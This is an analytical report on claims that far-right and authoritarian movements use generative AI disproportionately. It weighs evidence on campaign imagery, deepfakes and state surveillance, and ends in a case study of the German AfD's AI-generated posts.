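# Political Uses of AI and the Claim That Far-Right and Authoritarian Movements Are Adopting It

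## The claim, its terms and what would test it

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video in response to a written request. They became cheap and easy to use in 2022 and 2023, and people in politics took them up quickly, much as earlier generations took up direct mail and social media. Campaign staff use them to draft emails, consultants dub candidates' speeches into other languages, activists make memes, and some governments publish AI-generated videos. Police and security services also use AI surveillance, meaning AI that identifies, tracks or assesses people from images, messages or records. The users come from across the political spectrum.

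Many journalists, researchers and essayists argue that far-right movements and authoritarian governments stand out in their use of AI. Some say these actors use it more than others do, and some say they use it for different purposes, such as stirring up hostility to immigrants or watching opponents. The rival explanation, ordinary adoption, is that nearly all political actors, including the far right, pick up a new tool because it saves money or time or reaches more people.

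At first the concern was about deception in general. In 2023 an AI-generated image of a bombed Pentagon caused a brief fall in the stock market, and forecasters warned of a "deepfake deluge" in 2024, when more than half the world's population would have major elections. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2024 brought fewer deceptive fakes than researchers had expected. By the end of that year, though, the concern had become focused on the far right. A Guardian article, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe*, put far-right parties and activists, including Germany's AfD, "at the forefront" of the political use of AI as a weapon. It cited one researcher, William Allchorn of Anglia Ruskin University, who thought they had fewer moral concerns about AI imagery than established parties. In 2025 the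 essayist Gareth Watkins argued that AI images had become the aesthetics of fascism. A similar claim about the United States followed in 2026, when The Express Tribune (2026), citing a Reuters review, reported that Republicans seemed to be using AI in advertisements more often than Democrats and were following the lead of President Trump's White House. That October, at the height of the midterm campaign, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) said that the old warnings about deepfakes had come true.

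Within two years, the targets of the accusation had changed from European nativist parties to the Republican Party and the US government. These are different kinds of actor, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

### Far right, conservative, Republican, authoritarian

The PopuList, a database of European parties maintained by eight political scientists, has a usable definition of far-right parties as those that are both nativist and authoritarian. Nativism is the belief that only members of the native group should inhabit a state, and that outsiders threaten the nation. Authoritarianism, in this definition, is the belief in a strictly ordered society that punishes offences against authority severely. Cas Mudde, the political scientist whose work supplies the definition, described authoritarianism more loosely to The Globe Post as "seeing pretty much everything as a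 law and order issue".

The far right has two branches. The radical right competes in elections and accepts their results, but opposes the liberal side of democracy, such as minority rights. The extreme right rejects democracy itself and in some cases defends violence. According to the University of Oslo's guide to the terms, only a few parties in contemporary Europe are extreme right under a narrow definition, and Greece's Golden Dawn is the best known. Most of the parties in the European debate about AI are therefore radical-right parties, which seek votes and so have the same reasons as any other party to want cheap campaign posters.

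"Authoritarian" is the more ambiguous term. Glasius (2018) points out in *Taking off the blinkers* that scholars use it for two unrelated things: a regime that does not hold free and fair elections, and a set of values that an individual voter may hold. Someone who wants longer prison sentences can be authoritarian in the second sense and still strongly support elections. Far-right organisations differ in a similar way. According to the University of Oslo, some think that only a non-democratic regime can produce a strictly ordered society, while others merely admire strong leaders and want deviant behaviour punished.

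Most authoritarian regimes are not far right. The V-Dem Institute scores every country's democracy with the help of thousands of experts, and its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Near the bottom of its scale are China, a communist party-state; Saudi Arabia, a monarchy; Belarus, ruled by a post-Soviet strongman; Afghanistan, ruled by the Taliban; and Venezuela, whose government called itself socialist. A leaked document on Chinese censorship is therefore good evidence about authoritarian government, but not about whether Italian nativists use image generators more than Italian social democrats do.

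Glasius proposed a third meaning because the existing two don't help with elected leaders who behave badly in office. In this sense, an authoritarian practice is a sustained pattern of action by which people in control sabotage their accountability to those they control, by cutting off information or silencing them. Glasius does not count a single lie such as Trump's boast about the crowd at the 2017 inauguration, but the repeated allegation by several officials that millions of migrants had voted illegally comes much closer. Hungary's 2010 media law, which let a party-controlled board impose ruinous fines on broadcasters, is an example of silencing. The idea is particularly useful for the United States, where a simple label of "democracy" or "autocracy" would hide most of what Nord and colleagues describe. They judge that the country stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, with Congress's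 check on the president weakened most, while its elections had so far held steady.

Authoritarian aims are those that weaken political competition, free expression or the legal limits on those in power. Socialists, centrists and nativists can all hold them.

A conservative may care about low taxes, religion or gradual change, and need not be a nativist. "Republican" is broader still, since a two-party system puts very different people under one name. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) uses answers to 30 questions about values to identify several groups on the American right, including the No Apologies Right and the Pragmatic and Polite Right. Pew's *Unconventional Right* describes another, which is conservative on immigration and culture but differs from neighbouring groups on other issues. For this report, the differences that matter most are over authoritarianism. More in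 Common's *Beyond MAGA* (2026) sorts Trump voters into four types, based on surveys and interviews with more than 10,000 of them. Among MAGA Hardliners, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", 62% thought that the president should punish his opponents, compared with 8% of the Reluctant Right.

Who the labels apply to also changes over time. In polling cited in Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future* (2026), the share of Republicans calling themselves MAGA Republicans rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026. In Europe, as the European Center for Populism Studies' *Populist radical right* notes, mainstream parties have adopted nativist language and policies, which makes it hard to say where the far right begins. A count of Republican advertisements may therefore well include far-right material, but finding out how much requires checking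 the content or the sponsor's programme.

### What counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Daepp and colleagues found that journalists and researchers use the word much more loosely, applying it to sexual images made without consent, any believable AI-made scene, any AI depiction of a person, and everything a generative model produces. Daepp and colleagues use it only for hostile portrayals whose makers conceal the use of AI.

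Two careful researchers could count the same advertisement differently and both be right under their own definitions of a deepfake. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, October 2026) describes a spot from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, in which a lifelike version of James Talarico, the Democrat, rewrites the Book of Genesis and ends up drawing in a Bible with crayons. Talarico had made the remarks, but not in that setting. A disclosure label (a notice that content was made or altered with AI) appears on the screen after twenty seconds. The advertisement is a deepfake under the broad definition, but under Daepp and colleagues' narrow one it is closer to what they call a "deep roast", an obvious mockery.

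### Three claims

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Far-right and authoritarian actors use AI.
2. They use it more than others do, or differently.
3. Their use of it advances authoritarian aims.

A far-right party can use AI without using it at a higher rate than its rivals, winning more seats than expected or weakening democratic institutions. Suppose that a far-right party in a hypothetical country publishes 200 images during a campaign, and that 60 of them, showing smiling families and wheat fields, are AI-generated. The social democrats, who have a smaller staff, publish 100 images, including 30 AI-generated ones of smiling families and wind turbines. The far-right party wins about as many seats as pollsters expected and goes into opposition. The press stays free and the courts work as they did before.

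Claim 1 is true in this country, and a reporter could fill a page with accurate descriptions of the far-right party's 60 AI images. Claim 2 is false because both parties used AI for 30% of their images and made the same kinds of pictures with it. The far-right party's total is double only because it published twice as many images overall. Claim 3 is also false, regardless of what the party would like to do in government.

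Either of claims 2 and 3 can also be true without the other. The party might use AI for 60% of its images because it cannot afford a photographer, which would make claim 2 true without harming anyone's freedom. Or two governments, one far right and one centrist, might buy the same face-recognition system and use it to arrest the organisers of protests. The far-right government's use would then serve an authoritarian aim, but so would the centrist government's, and the difference that claim 2 asserts would not exist.

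### Separating the claims from ordinary adoption

Claim 2 is comparative, so testing it requires measuring a movement's use of AI against that of other parties, governments or periods. Without that comparison, a collection of far-right images is evidence only for claim 1. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) lists examples including a Republican primary in Kentucky where both sides used AI, a Democrat who used it to enlarge a crowd, and Andrew Cuomo, a former Democrat who ran for mayor of New York as an independent. These examples show that use is widespread, but not who uses AI most, because nobody has counted the advertisements made without it. The choice of comparison group also affects the conclusion. If left-wing outsiders use AI as much as far-right outsiders, and established parties on both sides use it less, then being an outsider explains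 the pattern better than ideology does.

Comparisons between parties also need to account for incumbency and funding. An incumbent has years of photographs and footage from the job, which a challenger often lacks. The effect of money is harder to predict, because a poor campaign gains the most from a free image generator, but a rich one can afford to make and air many more advertisements of every kind. Suppose that challengers in every party use AI in 20% of their material and incumbents in 10%. A party with 80 challengers and 20 incumbents will average 18%, and a party with the proportions reversed will average 12%. The first party's average is half as high again, for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) therefore puts incumbency, funding, office and party into a single statistical model of American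 candidates' AI use. This adjustment changes the question from whose AI content voters see most to whether another party in the same position would have used AI as much.

In claim 2, "differently" refers to the kind of use. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) distinguishes campaign operations (drafting text, sorting lists of donors), voter outreach (testing messages and tailoring them to particular groups) and deception. Many uses are open fantasy, which falls between routine drafting and hidden deception. A Georgia advertisement, for example, showed a candidate inflating a hot-air balloon by mouth. Hidden deception can also rely on text alone. In an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion that conceals who is behind it, the operators may use AI to reword one message hundreds of times so that it seems to come from hundreds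 of people. If far-right parties used AI at the average rate but mainly for deception, claim 2 would hold in its second form.

Open fantasy can be harmful even when it fools nobody. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that his team made an image cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial, and that the message still got through. But this is persuasion, which parties have always attempted with whatever tools they had, and they could make nasty cartoons before AI.

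The effect of AI therefore needs its own test. Millions of views do not show that a video changed anyone's mind, and the fair comparison is with the same message made without AI. Claim 3 requires more evidence still. AI could advance authoritarian aims indirectly by helping a party that holds them win power, but showing this requires evidence that AI won the party votes it would not otherwise have had. AI could also advance those aims directly by helping officials find critics, silence them or drown them out.

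The direct route usually requires state power. Glasius's definition covers only actors who control other people, and an opposition party, however extreme, cannot fine a television station or search a phone. Even ordinary software can matter a great deal when a ministry holds it, because one agency may use a program that matches names across databases for routine office work while another uses it to track dissidents. Evidence that a government used such tools against rivals, critics or legal limits would support claim 3 far better than any amount of campaign imagery, but it would not show whether that government is far right.

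### Selection bias and undercounting

Selection bias is error caused by choosing cases in a way that favours one answer. Someone who searches only far-right accounts for AI images will find examples only from the far right. The press can unintentionally create the same bias because routine uses, such as drafting a newsletter with AI, are not newsworthy. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite scholars who think that reporting on AI in elections leans towards deepfakes and politically extreme cases, and Jungherr and colleagues make a similar complaint.

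Counts of political AI use can also be too low, because much of it leaves no visible trace. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies AI advertisements in American politics through news reports, disclosure labels and staff who flag suspicious visuals. News reports favour outrageous advertisements, labels identify only sponsors who admit to using AI, and staff notice only visuals that look AI-generated. The report states that its total is too low. Detection software also misses AI use. Among 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, Gueorguieva and colleagues' detectors found no AI content for 48%. Some of this is to be expected, since most of the tools were for outreach or logistics and might never have produced a public post, but it makes public content a poor guide to how many campaigns use AI.

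Researchers can undercount AI advertisements and still get the ratio between parties right, as long as they miss the same share of each party's. If they miss a larger share of one party's, the ratio will be wrong. If two parties each make 100 AI advertisements, one specialising in wild fantasies and the other in discreet retouching, researchers might spot 60 of the fantasies and 20 of the retouched ones. They would then report that the first party made three times as many, when the parties differed only in style.

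## Why AI might suit far-right or authoritarian politics, and why it might not

Even if researchers could identify every AI-generated image that parties posted, and found that far-right parties posted the most, they would still have to explain why. Far-right parties might like how AI images look, worry less about deceiving people, or have too few staff to manage without AI. These explanations lead to different expectations about what other parties will do and how long the gap will last. Two other arguments, about governments and companies rather than campaigns, are that AI makes rulers less dependent on the people who carry out their orders, and that the owners of AI companies and right-wing governments have common interests.

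### Taste

The best-known argument that AI suits far-right politics is Gareth Watkins's *AI: The New Aesthetics of Fascism*, published in New Socialist. Watkins argues that the right likes realistic, sentimental pictures that are open to only one reading, and that it also enjoys seeing its enemies hurt. He adds that image generators produce such pictures easily and without artists and designers, who are often on the left. He concludes that the right uses AI images because they suit its politics, and not only because they are cheap. His examples include a picture the British activist Tommy Robinson posted of soldiers on D-Day walking into the sea, and images from a leader of Britain First, a small far-right group, of Muslim men laughing at sad white girls on public transport.

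DIZH's *The language of digital fascism* briefly summarizes a newspaper article in which Roland Meyer, a professor of digital cultures and arts in Zurich, argues that right-wing extremists and technology companies use AI to package ideological messages in familiar, harmless-looking styles, such as that of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Watkins thinks AI images appeal because their ugliness insults people who care about art, whereas Meyer thinks they are dangerous because they look charming. The two could be right about different images, but if both ugly and charming pictures count as evidence of a fascist aesthetic, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against one.

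The claim about stereotypes is easier to explain because it has a plausible mechanism. An image generator learns statistical patterns from billions of pictures, so it can absorb the prejudices in them, as Kruschinski and Votta (2026) point out in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*. Someone who wants a stock villain or an idealised national family may therefore get one with little effort. Rieger and Haim, two communication researchers, mention the use of generative AI to emphasise supposedly "Aryan" features.

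People on the left also make AI images, some of them just as mocking. In April 2023 several news outlets covered "Rupublicans", an Instagram account whose creator used the image generator Midjourney to put politicians opposed to LGBTQ rights in drag. One picture shows Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, in a library, with a caption about banning books. *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds* (Stapleton, Taylor et al., 2023) places the account in the tradition of the political cartoon, which used to require someone who could draw. The creator and his husband wanted to make people laugh at politicians they considered harmful to them. The technique is much the same as in images that laugh at immigrants, though there is a moral difference between the two, as Watkins would presumably agree.

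Not all writers who sympathise with Watkins think the connection is fixed. In *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, Demos (2026) calls AI a new aesthetic of fascism but also describes Lego-style Iranian AI memes that mock American power with pop-culture jokes. Iran's government is authoritarian, but these memes have little to do with nostalgia for a lost national past. Demos also argues for a "non-fascist AI", citing Forensic Architecture, a research group that trained image-recognition software to spot one manufacturer's tear-gas canisters so that the company could be held to account.

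A few counterexamples are enough to refute Watkins's statement that AI "propagandises exclusively for the worst ideologies", but not the weaker claim that far-right parties use AI disproportionately for nostalgia, stereotypes and cruelty. Researchers could test the weaker claim by comparing the subjects of different parties' AI images, though they would also need to look at what the same parties posted before 2022. If Britain First was already making the same pictures with stock photographs and editing software, then AI made its propaganda cheaper to produce but didn't make it more fascist.

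Watkins also makes a bolder prediction, that AI would repel the right if it could make competent and surprising art. If so, far-right interest should fall as image generators improve, and they have improved a great deal since Watkins wrote. By December 2025, Hames had concluded in *The Far Right Likes to Hallucinate Threats. So Does AI* that, without a lot of time and resources, it was almost impossible to tell whether a carefully made still image was substantially AI-generated. Reports from the 2026 American midterms give no sign that the right has lost interest, although they are about Republicans in general. This counts against the idea that AI art appeals to the right because it is ugly, but not against Meyer's version.

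### Scruples

In ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), Stephanie Geise, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, attributes the far right's use of AI to its having "fewer qualms" than others about using whatever methods are available, including ethically questionable ones. William Allchorn makes the same argument in remarking that the far right has fewer moral concerns. The argument assumes that some ethically questionable uses of AI are effective and that established parties choose to avoid them, which gives an advantage to far-right parties that don't. ZeMKI reports that the AfD was quick to exploit AI, as it had been with TikTok a few years earlier, and that other parties benefit less partly because they stick to ethical principles.

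Before Germany's 2025 federal election, several established parties signed a fairness agreement in which they promised to label AI-generated content and not to use AI to impersonate people. Kruschinski and Votta argue that such an agreement constrains the parties that sign it more than those that don't. A party outside the agreement can publish a fake recording of an opponent, knowing that the opponent has promised not to do the same. The AfD has shown that it is willing to publish voice fakes. Blätter, a German political monthly, describes an Advent calendar of 24 AI-generated ones that the national party published on social media.

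A party may avoid publishing deceptive images because it has a lot to lose rather than because it has scruples. Kruschinski and Votta note that established parties have centralised procedures and a cautious culture, and that journalists and fact-checkers watch them closely. An established party that publishes a deceptive image risks its reputation with voters who believe the press, while a party whose supporters already distrust journalists risks much less. On this view, the AfD is making a calculation that a left-wing party with equally distrustful supporters would also make.

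Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by studying far-right parties that have become respectable enough to fear a scandal. If these parties become as careful as their rivals, reputation is the better explanation, and if their behavior doesn't change, Geise's is. Researchers could also compare different uses of AI. Drafting a newsletter raises no qualms, so a party with fewer scruples should differ from its rivals in its use of realistic fakes and unlabeled AI content, but little in its office work. The advantage should also shrink once established parties stop holding back.

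### Outsiders

A third explanation does not depend on ideology. Small challenger parties have little money for photographers and designers, and journalists tend to ignore them or treat them with hostility. AI makes professional-looking images almost free, and social media lets a party publish them without going through a newspaper. Challengers should therefore gain the most from AI, and since many far-right parties are challengers, they should be prominent among its users.

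Political scientists had this debate about the internet long before generative AI. As Kruschinski and Votta explain, supporters of the "equalization" hypothesis expect a cheap new medium to help small parties compete with large ones. Supporters of the rival "normalization" hypothesis expect large parties to bring their money, expertise and followers to the new medium and stay dominant. A large party can pay for better AI tools, trained staff and lawyers to check the results, so the outsiders' advantage may not last.

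Watkins prefers another argument but supplies some evidence for the outsider one, acknowledging that a group as small as Britain First could hardly justify hiring a full-time designer. Hames gives a more striking example, *The Will Stancil Show*, a racist cartoon about a liberal American lawyer. Its neo-Nazi creator made it entirely with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for much less than ordinary animation costs. Hames also examined a photograph of White Vanguard, a tiny British neo-Nazi group, in which twelve people in black stand behind a banner. One man seemed to have only one leg, and someone had an extra arm. One online detector gave a 100% likelihood that AI had altered the image and another found that it hadn't, so Hames could not determine whether AI had added half of the people. A small group has an obvious reason to look larger, whatever it believes, and the Democrat who used AI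 to enlarge a crowd had a similar reason.

If parties adopt AI because they are outsiders, left-wing, centrist and single-issue challengers should use it about as much as far-right challengers of the same size. Some evidence supports this. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that both the AfD and Volt, a pro-European party, used AI successfully in their 2024 campaigns. Kruschinski and Votta found that Germany's minor parties as a group used AI images at a higher rate than its major parties in 2025.

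The AfD fits this explanation less well. By 2025 it had many seats in parliament and substantial resources, yet it still used far more AI imagery than the other major parties. Kruschinski and Votta conclude that this was partly a strategic choice, and that ideology and attitudes to norms may matter alongside money. But the AfD is still an outsider despite its resources, because the other parties refuse to work with it. Blätter describes it as a "digital native" that has concentrated on communicating directly with citizens since it was founded, and it may have kept the habits of a small party as it grew. A better test would measure isolation and poverty separately and include some isolated left-wing parties.

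All three explanations of campaign use also have to account for timing, because parties of every kind eventually take up a successful medium. Maurer's *AfD, SPD und Linke* (September 2026) attributed the success of Germany's far-right AfD, its Social Democrats and its Left party to the same combination of strong leading candidates and enormous reach on social media. If AI spreads in the same way, differences between parties in a 2025 count may reflect who started early and may almost disappear by 2029. A gap that stayed wide for several elections, after every party had the tools and the experience, would be much better evidence that ideology matters.

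### Rulers and their staff

The argument about control applies to governments, and it runs as follows:

1. A ruler cannot repress people alone, and needs censors to read messages, police to watch and arrest critics, and soldiers to stop uprisings.
2. These people can refuse, work slowly or change sides, so a ruler has to keep enough of them loyal.
3. AI can do a growing share of the reading and watching, and perhaps some of the violence.
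4. A ruler with AI therefore needs the cooperation of fewer people.

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, lists five ways AI could empower authoritarian rulers, among them better surveillance and automated violence. It also includes an economic route, in which AI replaces human labour, wealth becomes more concentrated, and the rest of society is less able to resist. Rulers of any ideology would benefit from needing fewer police, so the argument gives no reason to expect far-right governments in particular to adopt AI.

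*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the most detailed recent reply. Software that predicts who is dangerous flags anyone whose level of suspicion is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people. Since serious opponents are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. If a city of one million people contains ten whom the government has reason to fear, and the system judges 99% of people correctly, it will probably flag all ten, along with 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. The police can either ignore the alerts or employ many people to check them, although AI was supposed to make those people unnecessary.

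Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but the number of false alarms depends heavily on the model's accuracy. At 99.99% accuracy, false alarms in the same city would fall from about 10,000 to about 100, which a small office could investigate. Their other two reasons for doubt would apply even to a more accurate model. People who know they are being watched change their behaviour, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so last month's data become a poor guide. Local officials also manipulate the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

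They also concede that AI is good at recognising people whom the state already suspects, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human investigators. That may be enough for many governments, since the best-known opposition leaders are easy to identify. Fear also helps these governments, because citizens who believe the system detects everything may censor themselves even if it detects very little.

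Two of Anastasopoulos and Lian's cases bear on whether rulers can manage with fewer people. During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an abuse that damaged trust in the system. It also supports the control argument, since a few officials could keep protesters away without arresting them. Iran provides stronger evidence against that argument. Its government put up AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still depended on men who were willing to shoot.

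Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) raise a different objection in *Spirals of Delusion*, that AI may leave rulers badly informed. Democratic leaders learn from elections, protests and a free press when a policy is failing. Autocrats get less of this information because people are afraid to give it. Software that infers the public mood from data looks like a good substitute, but its data come from the same frightened citizens and ambitious officials. If a government trains a system to find dissidents using old arrest records, the system will tend to reproduce the suspicions of the police who made the arrests, and few people will dare to point this out. Automatically deleting online complaints also leaves rulers less informed, because it removes evidence of what is going wrong.

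Their example is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, whose success Xi credited partly to big data and AI. Xi later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into urban apartments to improve the poverty statistics. This shows that bad data can mislead an autocrat, as it could long before AI, but it doesn't show that AI made the problem worse. A misinformed ruler also doesn't necessarily lose control, because a government can misjudge its economy for years and still be able to locate its critics.

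If the control argument is right, governments that adopt AI surveillance should need fewer censors and police for the same amount of repression, and should cope better when some of those employees defect. These governments should instead need more people to handle the alerts the systems produce, and should alternate between crackdowns and sudden retreats, if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right. Personnel records would help settle the question, but authoritarian governments seldom publish them.

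### Owners and governments

Watkins also argues that AI investors and right-wing politicians can help each other, and calls this "class solidarity". Investors have bet about $1 trillion on AI, according to a Goldman Sachs figure that Watkins cites, and need customers and political friends to make a profit. Right-wing politicians want rich allies and dislike restrictions on business. In this account, a politician who posts AI images is showing support for the industry as well as saving money on a designer. Demos adds that billionaires own the platforms where political images circulate, so making better images is not enough for left-wing artists to compete.

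American policy offers some support. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and an Axios analysis quoted in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* called Republicans "the AI party" because Trump's views are in effect the party's orthodoxy. Commercial influence may also play a part. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, January 2026) found suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. If a company was behind the posts, however, that would suggest it had to buy support because shared interests were not enough to secure it.

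The argument does not easily explain why centre-left governments also want AI investment. Britain's Labour government promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the country, and the party had earlier posted an AI video of animals acting out its policies, which it had to take down. Watkins suggests that Labour has accepted the industry's efforts to make AI seem normal, and that it perhaps believes only conservative values are legitimate. But if even a centre-left party's enthusiasm for AI is evidence of right-wing influence, no party's enthusiasm could count against the theory. A simpler explanation for Labour's enthusiasm is that governments want investment.

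### Right-wing opposition to AI companies

Some of the best-known figures on the American populist right are attacking the AI industry, which is a larger problem for the idea of an alliance. In 2025 Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into their main budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how opposition to the moratorium brought together left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and two people it calls far-right populists: Marjorie Taylor Greene and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

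That September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference that AI "threatens the common man", as his office reported in *ICYMI* (2025). WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* also quotes him as saying that the AI revolution "entrenches the power of the people who are already the most powerful", and reports that Bannon denounced AI from the main stage. By January 2026, Hawley was trying to turn the party against the technology companies by talking about children's safety, jobs and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) quotes DeSantis in June calling the administration's attempt to override state laws "bad policy" and "even worse politics".

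Bannon's criticism is the most sweeping. He told ABC News that AI could "crush the working class", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, which also quotes him calling AI "corporatism and crony capitalism" on a podcast. Raw Story's *Dozens of MAGA voices confront Trump over major disagreement* reports that he joined more than 60 conservatives in a letter asking Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. On September 15, 2026, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at a Washington conference on the dangers of AI. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).

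These statements make it hard to claim that the right as a whole shares the interests of AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence about how the right uses AI. Hawley and Bannon object to lost jobs, harm to children and the power of billionaires, and someone can hold all those views and still regularly use AI to make campaign videos. Someone can also oppose the companies and want a very strong president. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that at the September conference Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred executive action by Trump because legislation would take too long.

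The claim of shared interests therefore fits the Trump administration better than the movement behind it. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* describes a coalition split between Musk's "techno-oligarchs" and Bannon's populists. If the techno-oligarchs' interests drive policy, the administration should keep siding with AI companies even when its voters object.

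### What each argument predicts

| Argument | If it is right, observers should find | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Far-right AI images contain more nostalgia, stereotypes and cruelty than other parties' AI images or the far right's own earlier pictures | Similar images across parties, or no change from before AI |
| Scruples | The far right leads in unlabelled realistic fakes but not in routine office uses, even when it has a reputation to protect | Other parties with little to lose behave in the same way |
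| Outsiders | Challengers of every ideology use more AI than established parties | Far-right parties use more than equally poor and isolated rivals |
| Control | Governments with AI need fewer censors and police for the same repression | Staff numbers rise, or rulers still depend on mass force |
| Shared interests | Right-wing governments favour AI companies more than other governments do, even against their own voters | Governments of the left court the companies equally, or populists on the right win limits on them |

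## Investigations of far-right parties and movements

Germany's AfD is probably the best-documented far-right user of AI in Europe. Researchers have collected hundreds of its posts, and reporters have tested one of its tools. Norbert Kleinwächter, an AfD member of parliament, posted an AI-generated image on Facebook in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. German media took notice in March 2023, when he posted one that depicted migrants as a public threat. By September 2024 the party was running AI-generated advertisements in Brandenburg, an eastern state where it led the polls. KBIA (2024) reported that in one advertisement, a narrator asked viewers to choose between keeping their weekly market and seeing their town overrun with drug dealers. Alisa Schellenberg, a political editor at the newspaper Die Zeit, thought the advertisements portrayed Germans much as Nazi propaganda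 had, with blond hair, broad chests and perfect posture.

### The AfD's posts

The most detailed investigation of this material, *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, came out in February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, gathered 883 posts containing AI-generated content from 92 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The posts date from April 2023 to November 2024. More than 350 came from the AfD, including its national and state accounts and those of its politicians, and the rest came from sympathetic magazines, community pages, music channels and individual supporters.

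The analysts collected the posts by hand, starting from a list of AfD accounts and other far-right accounts. TikTok had banned the party's main account in 2022, so on that platform they relied on what the recommendation feed showed them. To decide whether a post contained AI material, they looked for signs such as deformed hands, garbled lettering, glossy skin and lips that didn't match the speech. They also used TrueMedia, a detection service that has since closed. They included a post if it had at least one of these signs or a high enough TrueMedia score.

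This method can produce both false positives and false negatives. The analysts treated unlikely scenes, such as government ministers dressed as homeless people, as one sign of AI, but anyone with ordinary editing software could have made that picture in 2015. They will also have missed AI images with no visible flaws, and they found detection getting harder as the generators improved. They think the real amount of AI content was higher than they found.

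Many of the AfD posts attacked migrants as criminals, particularly over knife attacks and sexual violence, or as people living off the German welfare state. Others called for "remigration", the far right's term for the mass deportation of ethnic minorities regardless of their legal status. The party used AI to make rival politicians look ridiculous or repellent by altering their bodies, clothes and surroundings. Posts across the whole sample also included more flattering images of blond, blue-eyed families, Germanic myths and a strong country in need of rescue.

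These images fit the argument about taste well, but the AfD made the same points without AI. Democracy Reporting International's *The AfD on Facebook* covers more than 53,000 posts from over 950 AfD-affiliated accounts in the three months before the 2025 election. The sample, obtained through Meta's tool for giving researchers access to public data, was of posts in general. Their main theme was again a nation in crisis, and they often dated the decline to 2015, when Germany admitted large numbers of refugees. This is compatible with the conclusion that Hiller and Maristany de las Casas draw from their smaller collection, that AI complements the far right's established strategies and is no "silver bullet". The party used AI to illustrate a story it was already telling, including events for which no photograph was available.

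Democracy Reporting International goes further and presents AI propaganda, along with crisis narratives and fearmongering, as an explanation for how the AfD doubled its vote share. A study of one party's posts can't establish this. A long-running argument over immigration, an unpopular government and several widely reported attacks also worked in the party's favour, and its voters might have made the same choice if it had used only stock photos instead of AI images.

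The investigation's most useful figures give AI content as a share of all AfD posts. Between May and October 2024, that share was 23% on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. These shares are substantial enough to rule out the possibility that a few notorious images had created an exaggerated impression of the party's AI use. The monthly totals are harder to interpret. The analysts recorded between 43 and 47 AI posts from AfD accounts in each of May and June and 52 in October, but the lowest total was in September, when Brandenburg voted. With numbers this small, the total could dip because a couple of politicians who were enthusiastic about AI posted less.

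Fewer than 2% of the AfD's AI posts carried any notice that they were made with AI, usually in tiny type at the edge of the picture rather than through the platform's own labelling system. A month after the analysts reported the posts in the sample, the platforms had labelled none of them. The European Union's Digital Services Act encourages platforms to label AI content that people could mistake for something authentic. Nobody would mistake a painting of a blue train with an AfD logo for a photograph, but a viewer may take a realistic picture of a migrant committing a crime as a record of something that happened. The 2% figure covers both kinds of image, so it doesn't show how often the party deceives anyone.

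### Official and unofficial accounts

An investigation can also reveal connections that a count of images on official accounts would miss. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, cited by Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, reported that the AfD often had AI content made by Tannwald Media, an agency founded and owned by the far-right activist Alexander Kleine. The newspaper also found connections between the agency, the party and other pages that shared far-right AI content. Some material that looks like the spontaneous work of supporters may therefore come from people who do business with the party.

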